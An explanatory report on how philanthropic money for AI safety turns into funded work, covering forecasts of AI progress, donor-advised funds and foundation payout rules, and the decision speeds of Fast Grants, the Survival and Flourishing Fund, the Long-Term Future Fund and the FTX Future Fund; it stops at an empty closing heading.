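# How quickly philanthropic money can be turned into work that reduces AI risk

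## What happens between a fortune and the work it pays for

AI safety philanthropy is private giving for work that lowers the chance of advanced AI causing a catastrophe, whether people misuse it or lose control of it. Most of the money pays salaries. It supports researchers who study how to make AI systems behave as intended, testers who check new models for dangerous abilities, policy staff, and courses that bring newcomers into the field. The sums were small until recently. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate of about $9 million for all spending on AI safety in 2017.

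Since then the growth of AI companies has made many of their employees and early investors rich, and some of them want to give to this cause. Before their money can pay for any work, there has to be a share sale, a legal transfer, a search for projects, a contract and a round of hiring. Donors who expect AI to soon change the world worry that these steps will take too long.

### Short timelines

People in the field use "timeline" for the expected wait until AI reaches some decisive level. Someone with short timelines thinks that AI able to transform the world, or to escape human control, may arrive within a few years. That decisive level can be defined in different ways. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, distinguishes between the date when developers build a system with a given ability, the date when it changes the physical world, and a "point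 of no return" after which human decisions no longer alter the outcome. The point of no return should matter most to a donor, because safety work done after that point is too late.

As of late 2026, the main evidence for short timelines is the speed of recent progress. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The best figure in March 2025 was about one hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a newer and harder set of tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that pace, the horizon grows tenfold in a year. Most of the tasks involve software and have answers that a computer can check, so the trend is a poor guide to progress on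 work whose quality is hard to judge.

Forecasters have also consistently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. In August 2025 he expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers predicted when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematics problems with a $1 million prize each. Their median answer was about 2054, but AI appears to have solved such a problem in September 2026. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, made the largest errors, while the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Most of these errors concern what AI can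 do. Todd points out that predictions that AI would have little effect on employment and economic output by now have held up.

Current forecasts differ by a year or more. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, meaning roughly AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human research team working without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think this will probably happen in 2027, and give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. They assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The largest factor in the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, is improving its AI about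 twice as fast as it used to. METR would find anything from 1.3 to 3 times unsurprising, so they are putting a lot of weight on one uncertain figure about one company. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks forecasts of this kind rest on the wrong data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks and that records of real work inside AI companies show much shorter horizons. He draws on figures from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, whose *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Those tasks are all far shorter than 27 hours.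 But the success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks had doubled since March, from 23%. Naam's evidence is a good reason to doubt that 2027 is the most likely year, but a much weaker reason to plan on decades.

### A gift of $10 million, stage by stage

Suppose an engineer at an AI company owns shares worth $10 million and decides to give them all to AI safety. This gift would go through the same stages as real gifts of shares.

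The shares must first become saleable. While a company is private, its staff can usually sell only when it organises a sale, known as a tender offer. After it lists on the stock market, a lock-up normally bars insiders from selling their shares for around six months, and often from giving them away. Anthropic's shares have been subject to a lock-up since the company listed in November 2026. Even after a lock-up ends, company rules usually allow staff to trade only during certain windows.

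The price can fall in the meantime. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked people in the field how likely leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One reported that Claude put the odds at 10%, and would personally have guessed higher. Such a fall would turn the engineer's $10 million into $2 million. Chen suspects that several of the field's older funders also hold much of their wealth in AI, so they would lose money at the same time. Another commenter was less worried, because a crash would probably mean that AI was advancing more slowly and that money was needed less urgently.

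Next the engineer chooses a legal vehicle, mainly for tax reasons. Selling the shares first would incur capital gains tax, whereas giving them directly to a charity avoids it. But many small charities cannot handle a gift of shares, and the engineer may not yet know which charities to support. Rooney (2017), in *Have Donor-Advised Funds and Other Philanthropic Innovations Changed the Flow of Giving*, observes that people who suddenly come into money find it easier to decide to give than to choose recipients. An intermediary lets them make the first decision now and the second later.

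Once the money is in a vehicle, a grantmaker has to find, investigate and recommend grants. AI safety has few grantmakers. They can work passively, by judging the proposals that arrive, or actively, by spotting a gap and recruiting someone to fill it. Active work takes longer, but it is often the only way to get a new organisation, because the people best able to start one usually have jobs already. The grantmaker then checks the plan, the budget and the applicant's record, and asks how much extra money the group could use well over a stated period (its "room for more funding"). A research group of five that could sensibly grow to eight has little use for the whole $10 million.

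After a funder awards a grant, lawyers draft an agreement and a board may have to approve it before the funder pays. Large grants commonly arrive in instalments. A university will want to negotiate how much of the grant goes to its overheads. If the recipient is outside the United States, an American foundation has to either determine that the group is equivalent to a US charity or supervise how it uses the money.

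A new group must then register, open a bank account and apply for tax-exempt status, which can take months, although an existing charity can act as its "fiscal sponsor" and receive money for it in the meantime. Hiring also takes time, because candidates have to serve notice periods and some need visas. Good candidates may hesitate to leave a secure job for a group with one year of funding, so a funder that won't commit to a second year can delay the first year's work. New staff then have to learn the problem before they can produce useful work.

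### The legal vehicles and what they must pay out

American charities are called 501(c)(3)s, after the section of the tax code that exempts them from income tax. Donors can deduct gifts to them. In return, the charities may lobby only within limits and may not take part in election campaigns. METR and most AI safety research groups are 501(c)(3)s.

A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, may lobby for its cause without limit and may do some political campaign work as long as that is not its main activity. Its donors get no charitable deduction, which makes this money scarcer. The engineer has to think about this early, because foundations and donor-advised funds are bound by charity law, and shares given to one can no longer, in practice, pay for an open-ended lobbying campaign.

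A private foundation is a 501(c)(3) organization, usually funded by a single donor or family who chooses its board. It gives the donor the most control but takes the most work to set up. It can also be a poor choice for donating shares in a company that has not yet gone public, because the donor can generally deduct only what they paid for the shares, whereas they could deduct the current value if they gave them to a public charity or a donor-advised fund.

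Of these vehicles, only foundations have a general minimum payout. Section 4942 of the tax code sets it at about 5% of investment assets a year, gives the foundation until the end of the following year to pay, and imposes a 30% tax on any shortfall. Reasonable running costs count towards the 5%. If the engineer puts $10 million into a new foundation in January 2027, it must pay out only about $500,000 by the end of 2028. It may pay out more, but Rooney found that the foundations holding the great majority of assets paid out within about a percentage point of the minimum. A foundation that earns more than 5% on its investments can keep paying out the minimum indefinitely.

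A donor-advised fund, or DAF, is an account at a public charity, often one linked to an investment firm. The charity owns the money, and the donor advises on where it should go. The donor gets the tax deduction immediately, but federal law sets no deadline for paying the money out. A DAF also can't make grants to individuals, so an independent researcher can receive the money only through a host organisation.

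Critics say that DAFs let donors set money aside without distributing it. Rooney disagreed, citing an estimate that DAFs as a whole had paid out 20.7% of their assets in 2015, about four times the minimum for foundations. That figure is old, and because it is an average, active accounts can raise it while others pay out nothing. It also includes transfers from one DAF to another, as the fundraising consultant Alan Cantor objected at the time. A former congressman, Dave Camp, proposed a 20% tax on any gift still undistributed after five years. Rooney opposed a minimum payout, arguing that it would become a maximum, as it largely has for foundations. Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2026) complain in *Gilded Giving 2026* that the biggest donors prefer intermediaries to direct support, while taxpayers subsidise up to 73 cents of each dollar the richest give.

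Even Camp's rule would be too loose for someone with short timelines, since five years is longer than some of the timelines forecast above. A DAF is probably still the engineer's quickest route, because it can take the shares as soon as the lock-up allows. After that, the law doesn't require the DAF to pay the money out, so the pace depends on the donor and whoever advises them.

### Pledged, committed, paid and spent

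News reports about philanthropy tend to use "gives" for several different events. Money is pledged when a donor promises it, committed when a funder awards it to a named recipient, paid when it reaches that recipient's account, and spent when the recipient has used it for work. The invented gift might progress as follows, with cumulative totals in millions of dollars.

| Month | Event | Pledged | Committed | Paid | Spent |
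|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company lists and the engineer announces the gift | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | The lock-up ends and the shares go into a DAF | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | The DAF awards a new research group $3 million over two years | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | The first instalment arrives | 10 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 14 | The first two researchers start | 10 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| 18 | The group produces its first useful result | 10 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.4 |

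By month 6 the engineer has given up the shares for good and taken the deduction, but the money still counts only as pledged because no working charity has been promised it yet.

After 18 months, someone could truthfully describe this gift as $10 million or as $400,000. The lead time from the decision to fund the group to its first useful work is eight months. A faster grantmaker could have shortened the four months between the lock-up and the award, but not the lock-up itself. Over the same 18 months, a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would grow 32-fold.

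The same four states serve as the measure for every case that follows.

### How much the field receives in a year

Any total for 2026 has to be added up from funders' own reports, which measure different things. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, reported on its website at the end of 2025 that it had directed $89 million to the field. By June 2026 it reported $266 million, an increase of $177 million in half a year. Macroscopic Ventures planned to donate $100 million in 2026, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund between $20 million and $40 million. If Longview kept up that pace, these three funders alone would account for about $480 million in 2026. Coefficient Giving, long the field's largest funder, was on course to more than double its AI safety grants, and the OpenAI Foundation had also begun to give.

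Philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2026 is therefore probably well over half a billion dollars. This estimate is rough because some grants may appear in two funders' totals, and because it combines money already directed to recipients with money that funders only planned to award. It also does not measure what recipients have spent, so it is not directly comparable with the $9 million figure for 2017.

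Much larger sums may follow. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) starts from an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, who led the carbon-removal purchasing fund Frontier, of roughly $370 billion in philanthropic assets and $37–100 billion a year in possible spending across all causes. Chuzeville then considers how much would be left for AI safety, given how much of the wealth donors can sell, how fast they pay it out, and which causes they choose. The payout rate alone makes a large difference. Ransohoff's range implies that donors give away 10–27% of the assets each year, but if private foundations held the whole $370 billion and paid out only the legal minimum, all causes together would receive about $18.5 billion a year.

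## Fast Grants and later funders that promise quick decisions

The wait for a grantmaker's decision is the delay a funder can most easily shorten alone, because its length doesn't depend on tax law or the stock market. The best-known attempt to shorten it was Fast Grants, a funding programme for COVID-19 research that opened in April 2020 and promised scientists an answer within 48 hours. People who fund AI safety still cite it as a model.

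### How Fast Grants worked

The idea for Fast Grants came out of a five-minute phone call in March 2020 between Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen (Stiffman, *How a 5-minute phone call between a millennial billionaire and an economist*, 2023). Leading virologists were waiting to hear whether they could spend their existing federal grants on the new virus. Collison and Cowen, joined by the bioengineer Patrick Hsu, opened applications about ten days after they had the idea. They did not have to build a funder from scratch because Cowen chaired the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University that already had charitable status and ran a programme of quick grants called Emergent Ventures.

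*What we learned doing Fast Grants* (Collison, Cowen and Hsu, 2021) describes an application that took under 30 minutes to fill in and could ask for $10,000 to $500,000. Only principal investigators (scientists who run their own laboratory or research programme) already working on COVID-19 could apply. The founders expected a few hundred applications at most and received about 4,000 within a week. Twenty reviewers, most early in their careers, graded the applications using software the team had written for the purpose. Within days the programme had committed about $21 million to 127 projects, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money*.

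At least three reviewers read every application that won money, but strong support from one or two of them was enough. *Early stage science funding* (Asparouhova, 2023) found the same rule at several rapid-grant programmes, whose staff look for a "champion" willing to stake their reputation on a project. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, 10 to 20 people typically review a successful application in three phases, and a decision takes 200 to 600 days.

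The founders also kept the requirements after an award simple. Recipients had to post their papers publicly before journal review and send a one-paragraph update each month. They could change their plans as long as the work concerned COVID-19. Universities could take at most 10% for overheads, which left little to negotiate.

Even so, not every applicant got a decision within 48 hours. *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results* (Borthwick, 2022) gives the dates for one recipient, the Toronto paediatrician Jonathon Maguire. He applied on 6 April 2020, heard that he had won on 16 April and had the money on 20 April. A Canadian foundation paid for the Canadian grants, which may have added a step. Two weeks from application to payment is still very fast for medical research.

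When the programme reopened in July, it promised decisions within 14 days instead. Fast Grants' *Fast Funding for COVID-19 Science* explains that many of the obvious projects were under way by then, and the science had advanced enough that it was often worth looking more closely at each proposal. In total, the programme received more than 6,000 applications and made over 260 grants, totalling more than $50 million. Stiffman reports that all of this money had reached projects by January 2022.

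Donors also moved quickly, and several gave seven-figure sums without speaking to the founders. Nearly all the early money came from individuals, which the founders attributed to institutions' reluctance to back something odd and unproven.

### What the recipients reported

In 2021 the founders surveyed recipients. Of those who answered, 32% said the grant had sped up their work by "a few months", and 64% said the work would not have happened without it. Collison, Cowen and Hsu published these percentages without saying how many people answered. The 64% would be about 166 scientists if all 260 or so recipients replied, but only 26 if 40 did. With so few replies, the respondents may also have been the most grateful recipients.

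The survey covered only recipients. They know whether they had other money at the time and whether the work was waiting for funding. They are much less able to say what would have happened without the grant, because that depends on whether another funder would have funded them two months later. They also have a reason to be generous about a funder they might apply to again. The natural comparison would be the roughly 5,700 applicants who were turned down, especially those who narrowly missed. If most of them found money elsewhere and did the work anyway, the 64% figure is far too high.

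Fast Grants' founders think most recipients might well have raised the money eventually, and their best guess is that the programme brought some important work forward by perhaps six months. Other evidence from the time fits that guess. In May 2020 Berkeley's press office reported that the NIH had not yet funded any of the university's many COVID-19 proposals. When Cowen's team asked applicants about their other funding prospects, the applicants often expected money in four to six months, if they were lucky.

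Some federal funding came faster. The National Science Foundation has two programmes for urgent or exploratory work that rely on its own staff for review and usually get money to researchers in under a month, according to the Institute for Progress' *How the NSF Moved Faster Than the NIH*. Scientists who qualified for either programme had less need of Fast Grants.

### Laboratories that already existed

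The notice for the second round, reproduced in UC Riverside's *Fast Grants Submissions have Reopened* (2020), gave priority to work "already underway (but lacking in funding)". This condition explains much of the programme's success. Recipients already had a laboratory, equipment, a university to run the payroll, and staff hired and trained years earlier, so Fast Grants only had to speed up the decision and the payment.

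Quick money helped much less when a project still needed something other than money. The founders paid for a number of American trials of existing drugs against COVID-19 and were disappointed that very few took place. The usual obstacle was the university's institutional review board, which must approve research on human subjects. These boards worked at close to their normal pace during the pandemic, as did many of the safety offices that approve laboratory work, so a project could still wait months for approval after a funder had decided in two days.

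The research itself also took time, and two of the funded projects reported results about a year and a half after the programme opened. John Bell's team in Ottawa, which normally designs viruses to attack cancer, used its grant to start work on a COVID-19 vaccine and published results in mice and monkeys in December 2021. Edward Mills of McMaster University received the programme's largest grant for a trial that tested several treatments at once. In October 2021 he and his colleagues reported that fluvoxamine, a cheap antidepressant, cut hospital admissions by up to 30%. Mills says the quick money let his team set up in Brazil and recruit patients early.

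Fast Grants did not speed up the vaccines, as its founders acknowledge. They attribute the vaccines' speed partly to three NIH grants at the University of Texas at Austin, made before 2020, which had produced a stabilised form of the virus's spike protein. The most valuable work of the pandemic therefore drew on research that a slow funder had paid for years before anyone needed it. A donor with short timelines may not have those years, but the example is evidence against assuming that quick grants made late can replace slower ones made early.

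### The case against hasty review

The founders estimate that each of the 20 reviewers spent 20 to 40 hours on applications, or 400 to 800 hours in total. With 6,000 applications, that averages four to eight minutes each.

Several scientists, including infectious disease specialists, doubted that such fast review could pick out well-designed studies. Critics also thought it would favour well-known people at famous institutions over younger researchers. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles donors and charities, summarises both complaints, citing a *Washington Post* article from October 2020 for the first and a *Vox* article from April 2020 for the second. In *Not so fast with fast funding*, Holmes and Rubin (2022) accept that fast funding worked as a response to the pandemic but oppose making it the standard way to fund science. They expect it would seriously harm transparency and equity,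 and doubt that it would make research more creative or efficient.

Collison, Cowen and Hsu reply that more reviewing time would not have changed many of their decisions. They report no test of this, such as having a second panel grade a sample of applications without time pressure. They concede that they aimed to spot promising projects quickly "rather than to optimize for perfection or fairness", and they do not recommend 48-hour decisions for every purpose. They gave no formal weight to an applicant's institution, yet a large share of the grants went to the top 20 universities. The best proposals may have come from there, or reviewers with a few minutes per application may have favored familiar names, as the critics feared.

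How much this matters for AI safety depends on when one expects transformative AI. Holmes and Rubin allow for quick funding in an emergency, and someone who expects transformative AI in 2028 will think the field is in one, roughly where virology was in April 2020. Someone who expects it in 2045 will think there is time for more careful review.

The model spread within a couple of years. Asparouhova traces several programmes to it, including Impetus Grants for research on ageing and ACX Grants, which the blogger Scott Alexander runs. She thinks the main limitation of rapid grants is their small size, because successful recipients soon have to raise money again and find it harder to hire.

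### Manifund and other ways to trust an applicant quickly

Fast Grants could decide in minutes partly because a university had already vetted every applicant. AI safety funders often get applications from people without that backing, such as an independent researcher or two friends who want to start an organisation. To decide quickly, these funders need some other reason to trust the applicant.

Manifund, a non-profit funding platform, makes quick decisions through regranting. It gives budgets to people who know the field and lets them award money on their own judgement, so a grant can be approved as soon as one person decides. The FTX Future Fund tried regranting on a much larger scale in 2022. Manifund's staff took Fast Grants as one of their models and had experienced waiting for slow funders. They argue that a group which hears a month sooner that money is coming can often start hiring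 a month sooner.

There is little evidence that Manifund is quick. In 2023 a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports similar projects, thought Manifund was the faster of the two and believed his own fund's slowness had been a key reason for Manifund's regranting programme. He had little reason to flatter a rival, but this was only his impression. Regranting also moves fastest for applicants whom a regrantor already knows. Other applicants must first get a regrantor's attention, and figures for decision times would not include that wait.

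BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, relies on what it already knows about applicants. It offers grants of up to $10,000 to people in its community, such as current and former students. Its *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* sets a target of about five working days. For grants above $5,000, staff may add a short call. A bad decision on a grant this small costs little, so there is less to gain from a long investigation.

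### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's two speeds

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grants mainly on behalf of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. For each main round it recruits a temporary panel of "recommenders", and Tallinn decides how much of the money each one controls. For every applicant, a recommender estimates how valuable the first dollar would be, at what point extra money would stop being useful, and how quickly the value falls in between. Software then goes round the panel, giving each recommender's next $1,000 to whichever applicant that recommender thinks would gain most from it.

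A group can therefore win a grant with one strong supporter, much as it could at Fast Grants. But the process is slow, so letting a single supporter champion a grant is not enough to make a funder quick. The recommenders have to read the applications, interview some applicants and meet several times, and nobody gets an answer until the whole round is finished. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says a round usually takes six to eight months from its announcement to the publication of results. For 2026, main-round applications closed on 22 April and the fund expected to announce its recommendations in September, about five months later. An applicant in an earlier round also waited about five months for a $90,000 grant, although two or three months had previously been normal.

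Charities typically receive the money within about 20 business days of winning a grant, but checks by the donor-advised fund that sends it can add one to three months. A charity that applied in April 2026 and won in late September could expect its money between late October and the following January.

An applicant who misses the deadline waits much longer. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists two main rounds in each year from 2020 to 2023, but the fund now runs one a year. If the 2027 round keeps the same calendar, a group that formed in May 2026 would wait 16 months, until September 2027, for its main-round decision.

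Speculation grants are meant to fill this gap. Tallinn or the fund's advisers choose "speculators", who can approve requests at any time without waiting for a round. An older notice, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Apply for Funding to do Speculative AI Safety Work*, mentions about 20 speculators with a combined budget of roughly $10 million. Most applicants hear back within a few weeks to a month, and most successful ones are paid within another month. The speculators also act as a filter for the slower main round. More than 95% of the applications that past panels evaluated had already won a speculation grant.

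Rejections take longer, because the fund sends them only after the current round's deadline for speculation grants has passed. Someone who applies early in the cycle could wait months for one. A quick rejection can be nearly as useful as a quick grant to someone deciding whether to take another job.

Lightspeed Grants, a one-off round in 2023, promised a reply within 14 days to applicants who opted into its "venture grants" and within 30 to 60 days to everyone else. It started with a budget of $5 million and eventually organised $9.62 million in grants.

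### The Long-Term Future Fund

Of these funders, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) has the best-documented decision times, because its managers discussed them in public. It started in 2017 and specialised in small grants to individuals and new projects. In 2023 it promised on its website to respond within eight weeks, and typically within four.

Asya Bergal, who used to chair the fund, gives the actual times in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023). The median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days, so about half of applicants heard back within the typical time. The mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days. Bergal calls the mean very unstable, but later in 2023 another manager gave similar figures, a median of about one month and a mean of about two. A mean so far above the median implies that a minority of applicants waited a very long time.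 Bergal also says the fund could not reliably answer time-sensitive applications in time.

On another occasion the managers reported faster decisions across all their funds, with a mean of 25 days and a median of 20 for applications from the previous 90 days. Counting only recent applications makes a slow funder look faster than it is, because the average excludes any decision that took more than 90 days.

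The LTFF's defenders said in 2023 that its peers were no faster, and one experienced fundraiser guessed that traditional foundations take three to six months. Both may be right, but applicants still make plans based on the date on the LTFF's website.

In 2026 the managers decided to close the fund. Caleb Parikh, who led it, says in *Closing the LTFF* that they had found other work they considered more valuable. He also describes legal friction with many of the grants he was most excited about. These went to individuals, companies or work close to policy, and they took a disproportionate amount of time and created risks for the charity that housed the fund. He found himself considering only grants the charity could easily handle.

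Up to three-quarters of the remaining money will go out mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new programme that uses SFF's software. It takes applications continuously, with a round planned about every three months, which would greatly shorten the wait for anyone who misses a deadline. Its first round was expected to distribute $15–25 million.

The rest will go to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which has full-time staff and will make grants typically below $150,000. EA Funds, which runs it, wants to give quick and reliable answers because people who can't get money in time may take a safer job or start a PhD instead. But it won't commit to a response time until it is confident of meeting it, and it warns that the first few months will be slower. That is sensible after the LTFF's experience, but it means there is no way yet to tell whether the new fund is faster.

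### Why a fund can promise days and take months

The table compares what funders promised or expected with the times they or their recipients reported.

| Programme | Promised or expected decision | Reported decision | Payment after the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Grants, first round, 2020 | 48 hours | Within 48 hours, by the founders' account; 10 days for one recipient | 4 days for that recipient |
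| Fast Grants, later rounds | 14 days | Within two weeks, by the founders' account | As fast as the university could accept it |
| LTFF, 2022–23 | Within 8 weeks, typically 4 | Median 29 days, mean 54 | – |
| SFF speculation grants, 2026 | A few weeks to a month for most | – | Within a month for most |
| SFF main round, 2026 | About 5 months after the deadline | About 5 months in one earlier round | About 20 business days, sometimes 1–3 months more |

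Much of the difference depends on how a funder handles too many applications. Fast Grants stopped accepting them when it had too many, and its reviewers only had to work quickly for short periods. The LTFF stayed open. Its grants rose from 34 in 2020 to 263 in the year to March 2023, while most of its managers worked part-time and had other jobs. When applications arrive faster than people can judge them, the queue grows, and a funder ends up breaking a promise it made in good faith when it made 34 grants a year. The LTFF had automatic deadline reminders, but these didn't give its managers more time to review applications. One former manager added that once a team has ignored one deadline, the next is easier to ignore.

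A shortage of money also causes delays. The collapse of the crypto exchange FTX in November 2022 also ended a major funder, and the LTFF had to raise its standards. Its managers held on to applications that would previously have succeeded, in case more donations arrived, and looked for other funders for them. They also spent time on fundraising that they would otherwise have spent on applicants. Fast Grants raised much of its money in advance and paused when it ran short.

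Every funder takes longest to decide on difficult applications. A promised decision time usually applies to the typical application, which a manager can accept or reject after a brief look. When an unusual project divides the reviewers, the funder holds another round of calls, and if the project involves a company or a person abroad, lawyers also review it. AI safety has many such projects because so much of its work is new.

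Cowen attributed his programme's speed to commitment from its leaders. "Part of it is just deciding to do it," he told Inside Philanthropy, and another part is putting the best people on it full time. A funder that did the same for AI safety could save a useful but limited amount of time. In the invented example of a $10 million gift, four months passed between the end of the lock-up and the award to a new research group. A decision in 48 hours would have moved the group's first useful result from month 18 to about month 14, if somebody had already found the group.

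## The FTX Future Fund, 2022

The FTX Future Fund opened in late February 2022 and lasted eight and a half months. Modeled partly on Fast Grants, it planned to give away at least $100 million that year and possibly as much as $1 billion. It supported work meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety and protection against pandemics. Most of its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the crypto exchange FTX, and three of his colleagues also made large contributions.

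### From launch to collapse

Four people ran the fund at first, led by Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving). They treated 2022 as a year for testing ways to give on a large scale. In its launch announcement, the fund gave applicants about three weeks, until 21 March, to apply. In a companion notice, it said it had also invited 21 people to try out a regranting programme, with budgets that expired after six months. In early April it expanded the programme to more than 100 regrantors and set aside over $100 million for them.

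*Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million by the end of June. For the total on 1 September, Fortune (2022) gives $160 million, while ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022) adds another $50 million from regrantors. The lower figure fits the June update better, because the $132 million already included regrants and the team expected to make about $25 million of further grants soon, which would bring the total to $157 million.

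All these figures measure money committed. In *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants*, Howcroft (2023) described the $132 million as "spent", but one recipient she interviewed had never been paid.

The fund's team resigned on 10 November (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. The team expected the fund to be unable to honour many of its grants. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of taking billions of dollars from FTX's customers to cover losses at his hedge fund, and a court later convicted him of fraud.

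### Results by route

The fund gave money through regrantors, the open call, and grants its own staff found. The June update compares these three approaches only a few months after launch.

| Route | Grants | Committed | Average grant | Staff time | Team's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | $185,000 | Less than half as much per dollar as the open call | Most promising; many grants the team would otherwise have missed |
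| Open call | 69 | $26–27 million | $385,000 | About twice what the team had hoped | Somewhat worse than expected, but still a reasonable return |
| Staff-led | 25 | $73 million | $2.9 million | No figure; a good return on time | As expected; the best projects would mostly have found money anyway |

Staff-led grants accounted for more than half the money but less than a tenth of the decisions. The easiest way for a funder to commit a lot of money quickly is to make large grants to organisations it already knows. The two largest staff-led grants were $15 million to Longview Philanthropy and about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Longview planned to use its grant to fund other organisations, so the money had to pass through a second grantmaker before it could pay for any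 work.

Only about $20 million went to AI. Regrantors made 60 of the fund's 76 AI grants, many of them small sums for students or people changing careers. Regrantors were the fund's main way of finding individuals who wanted to work on AI safety.

Most of the regranting budget was still unused in mid-June. More than half the regrantors had made no grants, while a few had spent their whole budgets and received more. Approval usually took less than three days, so slow approval can't have held the others back. Regranting was a part-time job, and many of them probably lacked either good ideas or the time to look for any.

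### How presumptive approval saved time

A grantmaker normally has to be persuaded that a project is good. At the Future Fund, the regrantor had already made that judgement, and staff approved the grant unless they found a reason to refuse it. Staff did not need to research the project from scratch or hold a series of calls with the applicant.

In May 2022, after some people accused the fund of carelessness, *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking* (Beckstead, 2022) described the checks that remained. A staff member looked for warning signs and, if necessary, asked colleagues to consider legal risks, bad publicity, harm to the community or interference with other funders' work. Technical experts reviewed some grants. A second staff member had to endorse each grant, and someone else gave final approval. The fund also checked for conflicts of interest and made sure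 that each grant was consistent with its charitable status.

Speed mattered in at least one case. A regrantor read a paper on biological weapons by Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity full-time. Leach soon had to answer a job offer from a law firm. The fund approved his $175,000 grant within 24 hours, and he turned the firm down.

These quick approvals depended on about three months of preparation. The team had designed the core of the programme by early January and spent much of the time until April consulting people about what could go wrong. It wrote guidance, ran a trial with the first group, and chose some participants at random to make the selection fairer. It also paid regrantors based on the quantity and quality of their grants, and part of that payment depended on whether the fund later chose to support the same projects itself.

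The Future Fund's staff thought that about 80% of the money regrantors had awarded went to grants the staff would probably have made without deferring to the regrantors. This suggests that the lighter checks did not let through much that the staff disliked. It is weak evidence of whether the projects would succeed, because the staff were judging by their own taste and most of the projects had barely begun.

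The fund did not publish its regrantors' names, so people outside their networks had no obvious way to approach them. Several commenters on the June update defended this, arguing that with a public list, an applicant could go from one regrantor to the next until one agreed to fund a bad idea. But secrecy makes favouritism harder to spot. One commenter pointed out that the open call had balanced the private programme, and by June the fund had no plans for another open call in the next few months.

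### The open call and its rejected applicants

The open call received more than 1,700 applications, and the fund accepted 4% of them. It aimed to decide on most within 14 days, and it decided on a large majority in roughly that time. About 12%, or some 200 applications, took longer because they were complex, expensive, submitted close to the deadline or in an unfamiliar field. Reviewers could quickly reject the many proposals that had little to do with the fund's goals, and they spent much of their time debating borderline cases.

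Some applicants who had to wait did not know why. The fund told one to expect news by 20 April. He heard nothing, wrote to ask in early May, and got an answer only after complaining in public. Another commenter thought the missed target showed that the fund had misjudged either its own capacity or the difficulty of the work. Beckstead replied that the website had promised decisions within 14 days for most proposals, not all, and that 99% of applicants had a decision by 10 May.

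The more common complaint was that the fund gave almost no reasons for rejections. One commenter, who worked with project leaders, said that established organisations had to explain to their supporters what a rejection from the field's richest new funder meant, but could not. Another commenter, Ferenc Huszár, doubted that a fund unable to comment on thousands of applications could allocate hundreds of millions of dollars well by reading them.

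Beckstead answered that writing to more than 1,600 people would significantly reduce what a small team could do that year, and that badly worded comments might lead to public quarrels or legal threats. A former TripleByte employee said the company had sent feedback to every job candidate it interviewed. Staff ticked boxes, and software assembled an email from prewritten paragraphs. He thought fears of lawsuits were much exaggerated.

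The critics were right that the fund could have done more. Its first reviewers had already scored the applications out of ten, so it could at least have told applicants whether they had come close. One rejected applicant, however, praised the fund for its quick decisions and lack of red tape, and hoped other funders would copy it.

Academics had a further problem, because their universities needed to know who the funder was. In the comments on the launch announcement, staff at the University of California's Berkeley, Santa Cruz and Irvine campuses asked for details such as the foundation's legal name or proof of its charitable status. Irvine staff said state tax law and campus policy required them to confirm that status before accepting the fund's low limit on overheads. The fund could have avoided this delay by publishing its documents at launch.

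### Unpaid grants and demands for repayment

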